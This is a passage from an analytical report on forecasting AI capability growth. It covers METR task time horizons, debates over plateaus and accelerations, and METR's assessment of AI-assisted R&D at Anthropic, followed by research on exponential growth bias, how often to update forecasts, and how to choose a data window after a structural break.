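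The gap in levels between benchmark tasks and company tasks is not evidence about growth, because a constant ratio between them would leave the doubling time unchanged. Part of the gap was also expected from earlier estimates, which Naam acknowledges, that an expert might finish some tasks up to ten times faster than METR's human times suggest. The benchmark values in his comparison are extrapolated. His ratios imply values of roughly 6 to 9 hours, which he derived from ECI scores, while the METR chart he shows ends at about 4 hours for Mythos Preview.

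His claim about growth matters more for forecasting, and the answer depends on the success rate. OpenAI reports that agents' success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. In March, agents had achieved 23% on tasks half as long, so at these success rates the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

METR's logistic formula gives a rough estimate for other success rates. The calculation below uses only OpenAI's two groups of tasks, taking their typical lengths as 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

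| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row comes from extending the curve far below the lengths of the tasks in the data, so it is much less certain. But it shows how Naam's slow growth and OpenAI's rapid gains could both be real. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, and a flatter curve raises the 50% length much more than the 80% length. In METR's tests, the 50% and 80% lengths had grown at similar rates.

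Neither row shows a long-run trend. Naam's comparison covers only June to October, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The mix of work also affects the results, since OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for its serving systems.

Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had pointed to exponential growth in METR's measure, the ECI, and RE-Bench (a set of research tasks). The critic's evidence is less broad than it sounds because METR's suite includes tasks from RE-Bench. Naam's evidence is also narrow, since it comes from two companies and covers less than a year.

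Naam notes that exponential growth can close a 100-fold gap in about seven doublings, and a 33-fold gap takes about five. If the length of company tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew at METR's rate since 2024, it would reach the benchmark's present level in about 15 months. It would take about 22 months at the rate since 2023, 32 months at the rate since 2019, and eight years at the 19-month doubling time in the table.

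## Can a plateau or an acceleration in AI capabilities be recognised as it happens?

Nobody has yet reliably recognised a plateau or an acceleration in AI capabilities within a few months. In February 2026, three researchers dated a slowdown to June 2025, but newer models soon rose far above their curve. Growth did speed up in 2024, and at Anthropic in late 2025, but the analyses that established this used about a year or more of data from after each change.

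### A slowdown dated to June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's task time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. METR, by contrast, had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data would not reach that point until far in the future.

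Their choice of scale helps to explain the early date. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the task time horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself. On that scale, a 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes is 14 minutes, while predicting zero for the first GPT-4 would be an error of only about 4 minutes. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts roughly ten times as much.

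A few recent models therefore largely determine the fitted shape. From late 2024 their task time horizons rose roughly in a straight line, as a sigmoid does near its inflection point. Fitted inflection points tend to fall near the latest reading anyway, as the simulated contagions described earlier showed.

The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This is weak evidence for a plateau, because Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid by minimising that error, while METR minimised a different one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they scored every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

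They also proposed a reason for growth to slow. Their second model splits a task time horizon h into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the model's release date, b is the ability of the base model, and r is the contribution of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. For models without that training, r is zero. Both b and r follow sigmoids, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

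Because the contributions of base models and reasoning multiply, their product could still look exponential if base models levelled off just as reasoning began improving rapidly. On this view, METR's trend continues only if another breakthrough arrives in time. Ge and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to judge how likely that is.

They prove a simplified version in which capability is the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth starts exponential, weakens as each component passes its inflection point, and stops after the last one. But a sigmoid's percentage growth falls from the start, so the percentage growth of such a product can only fall too. The growth METR measured, however, had sped up in recent years. The fitted model can match a speed-up only because its reasoning term switches on in September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview.

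### How the curves fared

Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. They wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their curves still implied results that could be checked against later models.

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, which the single sigmoid placed in June 2025. The curve must have been lower then than in August, when GPT-5 was released and measured at 137 minutes, so its ceiling can't have been much above 5 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Some of that gap comes from METR's new tasks, which had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and would raise a 5-hour ceiling to about 8 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours, so that model alone did not show that the adjusted ceiling had been passed.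 The interval for Claude Mythos Preview started at 8.5 hours, slightly above that ceiling.

The two-part model had a fairer test, because its predicted slowdown was still in the future when the forecast was made. The model stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. Extending a 196-day doubling time from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of about 7 hours on that date. In the model, reasoning was then about halfway to its ceiling and could add at most about one more doubling, which suggests a plateau around 15 hours. By November, according to the press reports cited in the previous section, models could finish tasks that take a person a working week. METR had changed its tasks again, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

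The model cannot be used to predict a plateau if its defenders can explain any continued growth by inferring another breakthrough, because it is then compatible with growth stopping and with growth continuing.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the paper first in a list of sigmoids announced too early. The list also included the solar projections described earlier and United Nations forecasts that repeatedly showed falling birth rates about to level off. Alexander accepts that growth in AI capabilities must slow eventually, but he objects to assuming that it will slow at the moment someone fits a curve.

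He thinks the best way to forecast the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. For AI, that would mean modelling factors such as data centre construction and the speed of algorithmic progress. A forecaster who can't do this should fall back on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that an unexplained process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from assuming that the forecaster has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. A trend that has lasted a years will end within another b years only if the forecaster arrived during the last b/(a + b) of its life. So

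chance of an end within b years = 1 − a/(a + b)

Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which gives a = 7 years. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the median time remaining is seven years.

However, he himself states the rule in terms of the time since the trend last changed shape. The table applies the formula to three possible starting dates, two of them from the analyses described below.

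| Starting date | Years so far | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, start of the current era | 7 | 22% |
| Mid-2024, around the first reasoning models | 2.5 | 44% |
| October 2025, faster growth at Anthropic | 1 | 67% |

The answer depends on the starting date, as it did for METR's doubling times. The rule also covers changes in either direction, so the 44% obtained by counting from 2024 includes the chance of another acceleration and is not the chance of a plateau alone. The rule is still a useful check on confident but unexplained predictions that growth will end this year.

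### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, describes a more careful test for the opposite change. The researchers used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's 50% task time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

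They fitted eight curves to each. The slowest was a straight line, meaning constant progress, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others, which fell in between, were a line with a break, several smoothly steepening curves, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

They then ran backtests with expanding windows. They fitted each curve to the early readings, scored its forecasts of the later ones, then added one more reading and repeated. For METR's measure, the earliest window ended in January 2024. They had chosen in advance a six-month forecast horizon as the main test. To see whether a curve's success depended on a single AI model, they also left out one reading at a time and checked whether a different curve scored best.

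Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of the four measures that progress had sped up since 2023. The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves also forecast well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The backtests therefore support a faster trend but do not show whether growth was still speeding up.

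Epoch AI repeated the test with daily data, made by carrying the best score so far forward to each new day, which produced hundreds of readings without any new measurements. On METR's new suite, a record-setting model had appeared about every three months since the first GPT-4, so a daily chart of the record would jump only when a new record was set and would appear to plateau several times a year.

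Daily readings give every month the same weight, whereas with one reading per release, a few months with many releases count more than a year with few. In another version, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive records so that more frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in every version.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The series also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They also cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they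 were independent.

Unlike the plateau paper, this test scored forecasts on data that had not been used to fit the curves. But choosing the winning pair of lines took some hindsight. Nobody fitting data up to January 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because o1-preview was not released until eight months later. Epoch AI published its test 19 months after that release.

### Three fast months in 2026

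By the time Epoch AI published, people were already debating another acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed two months later.

Some readers calculated growth rates from pairs of models. In *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov compared GPT-5.2's 394 minutes with the 870 minutes that METR first reported for Opus 4.6, 56 days later, which implies a doubling time of 49 days. The journal described growth as an accelerating exponential and expected tasks of 60 hours by July 2026. METR later lowered its Opus 4.6 estimate to about 12 hours (720 minutes). Even without that revision, its uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 was too wide for one pair of readings to show a growth rate.

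Benjamin Todd was more careful in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success, but on it or slightly below it at 80%. Mythos Preview looked more unusual. It represented about six months of progress in two months on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, the ECI. An outside estimate put it roughly on trend on the ECI itself, but a reader pointed out that this estimate was converted from Anthropic's figures, so the two indices were not independent evidence.

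Todd considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power, and could not keep increasing it at that rate. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model.
- Models were learning general skills for long tasks, which would make further gains come faster.
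- AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd thought a fluke or a burst of computing power was the most likely explanation for six months of progress in two months. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Todd preferred an estimate of 1.6 times. Because research also depends on computing power, he calculated that this gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, far too little to explain the acceleration.

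Revenue seemed to be accelerating too. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and combined growth can speed up just because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Suppose one company starts with a tenth of the revenue and grows tenfold a year, while the rest grows 3.5-fold. The total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither part's growth rate has changed.

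Todd named five indicators to watch over the next three months: Mythos Preview's task time horizon at 80% success, the ECI scores of the next one or two big releases, Anthropic's revenue growth, better estimates of researchers' productivity, and the price of computing power, which had risen 30% in four months after years of falling. The list was sensible because each indicator could help rule out one of the explanations. For example, a fluke would not raise the next models' scores.

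The early results were mixed. Todd expected a time horizon of about 6 hours at 80% success if the acceleration was real. METR's chart later showed about 4 hours, still far above the roughly 1 hour of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, scored only about 1 point above the company's old AECI trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 did not set a new record, so its score was weak evidence of how fast the frontier was moving.

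### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports as its main result that the company's AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Linear growth on this index corresponds to exponential growth in task time horizons, so growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate means that time horizons double in about half the time.

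Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in one year as it had in the previous two. METR's overall judgement was less precise than the interval: it put the speed-up on well-specified tasks at around 2 times, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varied between methods by more than the interval suggests.

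The assessment relied partly on models that the public could not use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone with only the public models could still describe Mythos Preview as a single step up, with no change in the pace before or after. He thinks the internal models rule that out. The estimated speed-up also rose as data came in, from at least 1.5 times in Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's estimate a few weeks later.

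A measured speed-up in growth depends as much on the earlier growth rate as on the later one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was a quarter higher than METR measured for that period, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.5 times.

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suggests why the baseline might be low. OpenAI's ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't steepen by a similar factor until late 2025. Each company therefore roughly doubled its speed once, and whichever was ahead set the frontier, rather than the industry as a whole doubling its speed twice. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

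METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Infobae gives the share as about 80%, with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against one of Todd's two favoured explanations. It also accepted that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so its account and nostalgebraist's could both be partly right. The two accounts imply different forecasts, because a delayed gain from reasoning training would leave Anthropic on a steeper but steady trend, while AI that speeds up its own development could keep steepening it.

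Outsiders can't settle this from the published report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to KSL, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

### What separated a break from one unusual release

A one-off jump and a faster trend can produce almost the same score for a single model. Anthropic's trend line for its leading models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. The table shows how far above the old line a new leading model should score after either a one-off jump of that size in April 2026 or a doubling of the growth rate in October 2025.

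| Months after October 2025 | One-off jump in April | Growth rate doubled in October |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +3.4 |
| 6 | +5.8 | +6.8 |
| 9 | +5.8 | +10.2 |
| 12 | +5.8 | +13.6 |

In April the two explanations differed by 1 point, which Anthropic treated as within the error for Opus 4.7. By October they differed by almost 8 points, or about seven months of growth at the old rate, which is why the models Anthropic trained between July and October were so informative. Testing Mythos Preview every day from April to June would have measured its score more precisely, but would not have shown what the next model would score.

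A jump alone could not explain the later models' results, but a jump combined with faster growth could. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview raised the figure to 1.69. After a year of data, there was little doubt that growth had become faster, though it was still somewhat uncertain whether it was 1.6 or 1.9 times as fast.

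dprkay also shows that the choice of models matters. Mythos models score higher than Opus models from the same period, so a line that moves from one family to the other will be steeper. The Opus models by themselves rose at 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos models. Those two lines would soon cross, so at least one of the rates can't last. The analysis warns that the error bars are large enough for the apparent break to be noise, although the interval METR gave excludes an unchanged growth rate.

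In both 2024 and 2025, the evidence for a break came from several successive models over a year or more. It was stronger when the analysis also examined each company separately, tested forecasts on later models, or checked whether computing power had grown faster. Surveys of staff were much less useful. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

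A real plateau would also take time to confirm. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an upper bound of 729. If progress had stopped there and later models had the same estimate and interval, the old trend, doubling every 131 days, would take about five months to pass 729 minutes. If the growth rate had halved instead, the trend would take about ten months to get that far ahead of the new models. Testing several new models could shorten the wait, since they share part of the error, which cancels when they are compared.

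The test tasks must also be hard enough for waiting to help. Mythos Preview had already reached the limit of what METR could measure reliably with its old suite. If later models had seemed to level off on those tasks, the cause could have been a lack of harder tasks, and further readings on the same suite would not have shown whether the plateau was real.

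## Do people forecast better when they see data more often?

Seeing data more often does not reliably improve people's forecasts. In laboratory experiments, people given more readings of an exponential series underestimated its growth more, and people who got sales reports every day made worse ordering decisions. In a large forecasting tournament, however, the most accurate people revised their forecasts often, but in small steps.

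### Extrapolating exponential growth

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) uses an index that rises from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1975. At the same growth rate, it would reach 22,026 in 1980, but most people expect far less. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. Stango and Zinman, quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, define it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively".

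A simple rule described the answers in Wagenaar's early experiments. If the true growth factor per step is e^b, people apply a factor of about

α · e^(βb)

with α at 1 or slightly above and β usually below 0.2. For the index, b is 1. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 would multiply by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72, and would expect about 400 in 1980.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) tested whether more data points improve forecasts in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. They gave 128 psychology students series of three, five or seven numbers covering the same rise, such as 3, 20, 148 or 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. The students had 20 seconds to say how high each series would go. Forecasts from three points were about three times as high as forecasts from seven. The number of years the series was said to cover made no significant difference.

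Every group's forecasts were still much too low. For the series ending at 148, the fitted formula gives typical forecasts of about 780 for people who saw three data points, 440 for five and 320 for seven. All are far below even the 8,100 the series would reach after four more years.

Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which get smaller as the points get closer together. The series had no noise, so the extra points added no information, and a regression would have given the same forecast from all three versions. Seeing fewer points did not help people understand the growth, since the estimates of β were close to zero in every group. Only α, the willingness to name large numbers, was higher with three points. Hiding readings from forecasters would therefore do little to improve their forecasts.

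Changing how growth is expressed helps more than showing people data more often. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people how many cases a spreading disease would cause. The correct answers imply that it started with 974 cases and spread for 30 days. When the question gave the growth rate as 26% a day, 90% of people answered too low, and the median answer was 15,000 cases, while the correct answer was about a million. When it gave the same growth as a doubling time of three days, 67% answered too low and the median was 256,000.

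Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of the people who saw growth rates expected others to underestimate the number of cases, but they underestimated it too. Even daily news coverage may not help much. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of five recent days in March 2020. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

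A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people extrapolate well. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found their extrapolations of linear trends largely unbiased. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found that people estimated epidemic growth much more accurately with a logarithmic scale than with an ordinary one. METR's plots of task time horizons use a logarithmic scale.

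The correct answers in these experiments assume that growth never slows. Schonger and Sele note that a logistic model may suit the long run better, and the exponential forecasts of solar capacity described earlier were too high. A biased forecaster could therefore be right, but only by luck, because the amount by which the bias lowers a forecast is unrelated to the level at which growth stops.

### Longer series

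In Wagenaar and Timmers's experiment, adding readings shortened the interval between them. Theocharis and Harvey (2019), in *When does more mean worse?*, kept the interval fixed and made the series longer. Errors were largest with five readings and smaller with one or two, or with 20 to 40.

*Judgmental Forecasting from Graphs and from Experience* (Theochari, 2013), the first author's doctoral thesis, describes two such experiments, each with 150 people. Everyone saw graphs of four kinds of series: one with a mild linear trend, one with a seasonal cycle, and two without a trend in which each value tended to be close to the one before. Each person saw 1, 2, 5, 20 or 40 points and forecast one step ahead in the first experiment or three steps ahead in the second.

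Theochari's explanation is that people switch methods as they see more data. People shown one or two points mostly repeat the last value. Those shown five try to extend a pattern but don't have enough data to get it right, while those shown 20 or more can see the pattern and extend it. The peak in error at five points was not clear-cut, since many differences between individual lengths could have been due to chance.

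Repeating the last value also worked well partly because most of these series changed little from one step to the next. On the seasonal series, where the last value was a poor guide, people with only one or two points did worst. The last value is also a poor guide for technologies that double every year or two, so the experiments give no reason to prefer one reading to five. They suggest that five yearly readings are too few to extrapolate by eye. On series with a trend, people's forecasts stayed too close to the last value, and this error shrank as the series got longer.

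Earlier studies disagree about how the length of a data series affects forecast error. According to Theochari, one found that the average error fell from 70.5 with five daily share prices to 49.7 with fifteen, but another found that errors were about twice as large with 40 quarterly readings as with 20. Theochari could not reconcile the second result with the new experiments.

### Daily reports and worse orders

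*Is timely information always better?* (Lurie and Swaminathan, 2009) reports four experiments in which people managed a shop's stock. In the first, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, 76 students played two 30-day games, ordering a perishable product for which demand varied randomly within a fixed range. Some got a sales report and placed an order every day, while others did so once or twice a week. All the reports contained daily sales figures, so the groups saw equally detailed data at different times.

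The students who ordered daily made less profit, especially when demand varied a lot. They seemed to give too much weight to the previous day. To see how much this can cost, suppose a shop earns $1 on each item it sells and loses $1 on each one left over, and daily demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Ordering 50 items every day earns an average of $25 a day, while ordering an amount equal to yesterday's demand earns about $17. Ordering the average of the past six days' demand earns about $24, so looking at the figures every day does little harm if the shopkeeper averages them.

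The experiment does not fully separate the effect of seeing data more often from that of acting on it more often, because the daily group also had more chances to change its orders. But people also tend to follow the latest reading in ordinary forecasting tasks. When readings vary independently around a steady level, the best forecast is their average, but Theocharis et al. (2018) report that people's forecasts are typically too close to the latest reading.

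A field experiment at an insurance repair company found a similar result, although it measured work performance, not forecasting. Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez (2016), in *The performance effect of feedback frequency and detail*, varied the feedback that 800 professionals received. Those who got detailed monthly feedback performed best, while those who got weekly feedback did no better than the control group.

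### Tournament forecasters who revised often

The best evidence for frequent updating comes from a 2011–2015 forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 people who worked alone on 481 geopolitical questions. They gave probabilities and could change them at any time until a question closed.

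Atanasov and colleagues divided these people at the median for how often they revised their forecasts and for how much they changed them each time. They compared accuracy on a separate set of questions, using the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, this is 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability given to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

| | Infrequent revisions | Frequent revisions |
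|---|---|---|
| Large revisions | 0.432 | 0.374 |
| Small revisions | 0.394 | 0.292 |

People who made frequent revisions started with forecasts that were no better than average, but their last forecasts were much better. People who revised in small steps were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct.

Small revisions were mainly a sign of a good forecaster. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, the final forecasts scored up to 4% worse. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger revisions. Telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would probably have made them less accurate.

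The effect of revising often is harder to isolate because nobody randomly assigned people to revise more or less frequently. People who revised often also logged in more and opened more news links, so some of their advantage probably came from reading more.

Forecasters in the tournament also updated rarely. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, including the first, and the median question stayed open for 81 days. The top 2%, called "superforecasters", averaged about five forecasts per question, but among them the link between frequency and accuracy was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The tournament therefore does not show that people forecast better when they check daily rather than monthly.

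These findings are compatible with the ordering experiments because new information was more useful in the tournament. In the shop game, yesterday's demand didn't help predict tomorrow's, so the students had little reason to change their orders. In the tournament, both news and the passing of time often affected the answer. For example, when forecasters estimate whether a president will leave office by 1 May, each week without relevant news should lower the probability, and a forecaster who never revises is left with an outdated number. A ten-year technology forecast, by contrast, gets hardly any easier in a week.

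### What one bad month is worth

Suppose a forecaster has four years of monthly data on a technology's use, which has grown by an average of 0.025 a month on the logarithmic scale, or about 35% a year. In month 49, use falls by 0.04, or about 4%. The new estimate of monthly growth is

(48 × 0.025 − 0.04) / 49 = 0.0237

The bad month is one of the 49 months in the span, so it gets about 2% of the weight, and estimated growth falls from 35% to 33% a year. With the yearly volatility of 0.15 used in earlier examples, a month at least this bad would occur about once every 15 months even with no change in the trend.

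The current level should be updated separately. If the drop is a lasting shock, the forecast should start from the lower level. If it is only measurement error, the regression line should barely move. The table shows the forecast for month 60, with use in month 48 set to 100.

| How the forecaster treats month 49 | Yearly growth | Forecast for month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing it | 35% | 135 |
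| As a lasting shock | 33% | 125 |
| As measurement error | 35% | 134 |
| As the new trend | −38% | 62 |

Looking at the data every month does no harm in the second and third rows. If the shocks are lasting, twelve monthly updates lead to the same growth estimate as one update at the end of the year, because only the first and last readings count. The forecaster reaches that estimate in frequent small steps, like those of the best tournament forecasters. The harm comes from the mistake in the last row, which someone who checks monthly has twelve chances a year to make.

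The 2% weight assumes steady growth over the whole four years. If the growth rate may have changed during that time, recent months deserve more weight.

### From the laboratory to technology forecasts

Exponential growth bias probably affects professional forecasters least when they calculate a trend with software, but it can still influence which results they find believable. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that the bias occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics, so a forecaster may reject a correct projection because the number looks absurd.

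The ordering experiments are most relevant to daily usage figures, where much of the variation is noise. But they make reacting to new data look worse than it is, because demand in the game had no trend and no lasting shocks. A forecaster who averages over the past month will be slow to notice a trend or a lasting shock.

The tournament is a good guide for questions such as what share of firms will report using AI next quarter. It is much less useful for predicting where adoption will level off, because its questions closed within months. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that small updates may not suit fields where information arrives in a few very informative pieces, as in clinical drug trials. New AI model releases can be similarly informative. Ajeya Cotra's more than fourfold revision after one release was far larger than a typical tournament update, but a release that reveals new abilities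 can justify a bigger change than another month of usage data.

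## How should a forecaster choose the data window?

The best window is long enough to average out random shocks but leaves out most of the data from before the last large change in growth. Forecasters rarely know exactly when that change happened or how large it was, so averaging forecasts from several windows is usually safer than relying on one.

### Bias and variance after a change in growth

Suppose the logarithm of a technology's use grew at 0.3 a year for many years, then at 0.5 a year for the last two, with volatility σ = 0.15. A forecaster who doesn't know about the change estimates the growth rate by dividing the total log growth over a window of T years by T.

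If the rate changed by δ, b years ago, a window longer than b years mixes old and new growth. On average, the estimate misses the current rate by −δ(T − b)/T, which is the bias. Shocks add a variance of σ²/T, as in earlier sections. Together they give

mean squared error = δ²(1 − b/T)² + σ²/T

For windows of b years or less, there is no bias and only the second term remains.

| Window | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error |
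|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0.150 | 0.0225 |
| 2 years | 0 | 0.106 | 0.0113 |
| 4 years | −0.10 | 0.075 | 0.0156 |
| 8 years | −0.15 | 0.053 | 0.0253 |

The two-year window does best. The eight-year window has the smallest standard error, but its total error is the largest because three quarters of its data come from before the change. On average it gives a growth rate of 0.35, which means a doubling time of two years, while the current one is 1.4 years.

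A smaller change or larger shocks favour a longer window. The next table gives the mean squared error in both cases.

| Window | Rate rises by 0.1, σ = 0.15 | Rate rises by 0.2, σ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0225 | 0.0900 |
| 2 years | 0.0113 | 0.0450 |
| 4 years | 0.0081 | 0.0325 |
| 8 years | 0.0084 | 0.0338 |

Four years is now the best of these windows in both columns. The ranking is the same in both because it depends only on the ratio of δ to σ. If the rate rises by 0.1 and σ is 0.30, the eight-year window is better, with an error of 0.0169 against 0.0250 for four years.

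Minimising the formula gives the best share of the window to take from before the change:

σ² / (2bδ²)

In the original example this is 14%, which makes the best window 2.3 years. In both columns of the second table it is 56%, which makes the best window 4.6 years. If the result is 1 or more, the forecaster should use the whole record. The sampling interval does not appear in the formula, so switching from yearly to daily readings would not change the best window.

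That holds for lasting shocks. If measurement error of 0.05 were the only noise, a regression on one year of daily readings would have a standard error of about 0.01, and the forecaster would have no reason to use data from before the change.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) prove a similar result for regression models in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Keeping some data from before a structural break helps most when the break is small or recent, or when the data became noisier afterwards. If the old data were much noisier than the new, dropping them is better.

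### Discounting old data

An expanding window keeps every reading, while a rolling window drops the oldest as new ones arrive. Exponential down-weighting also keeps every reading but multiplies each one's weight by a constant below 1 for every period that passes.

That constant matters as much as the length of a rolling window. In the original example, with a long record, weights that halve every year give a mean squared error of 0.0103, slightly better than any single window. The error rises to 0.031 if the weights halve every three months and to 0.022 if they halve every four years. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2012), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, choose the discount rate by minimising forecast errors, and report that this performed well on 191 British and American economic series.

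In *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) compared these methods on simulated series whose average shifted once, after about 110 readings. If each reading is one period's growth, the shift is a change in the growth rate. They forecast one period ahead from reading 100 to reading 150. The table shows each method's typical error divided by that of an expanding window, so numbers below 1 are improvements.

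| Method | No shift | Small shift | Shift three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 readings | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Last 60 readings | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Weights falling 5% per reading | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Average of forecasts with weights falling 10%, 20% and 30% | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Test for a break, then switch to newer data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

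The short window improved forecasts most after the large shift but made them 9% worse when nothing had changed. Averaging over all windows achieved much of that improvement and made forecasts only 1% worse without a shift. Fast discounting was risky, with errors a quarter larger when there was no shift.

Testing for a break was safe but improved the forecasts little. The forecasts used the full record until the test signalled a break, then gradually shifted to the newer data. Much of the test period had passed by the time enough new data had arrived. Eklund and his co-authors found broadly similar results for many British and American economic series, and no method was best in every case.

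### Dating the break or averaging over windows

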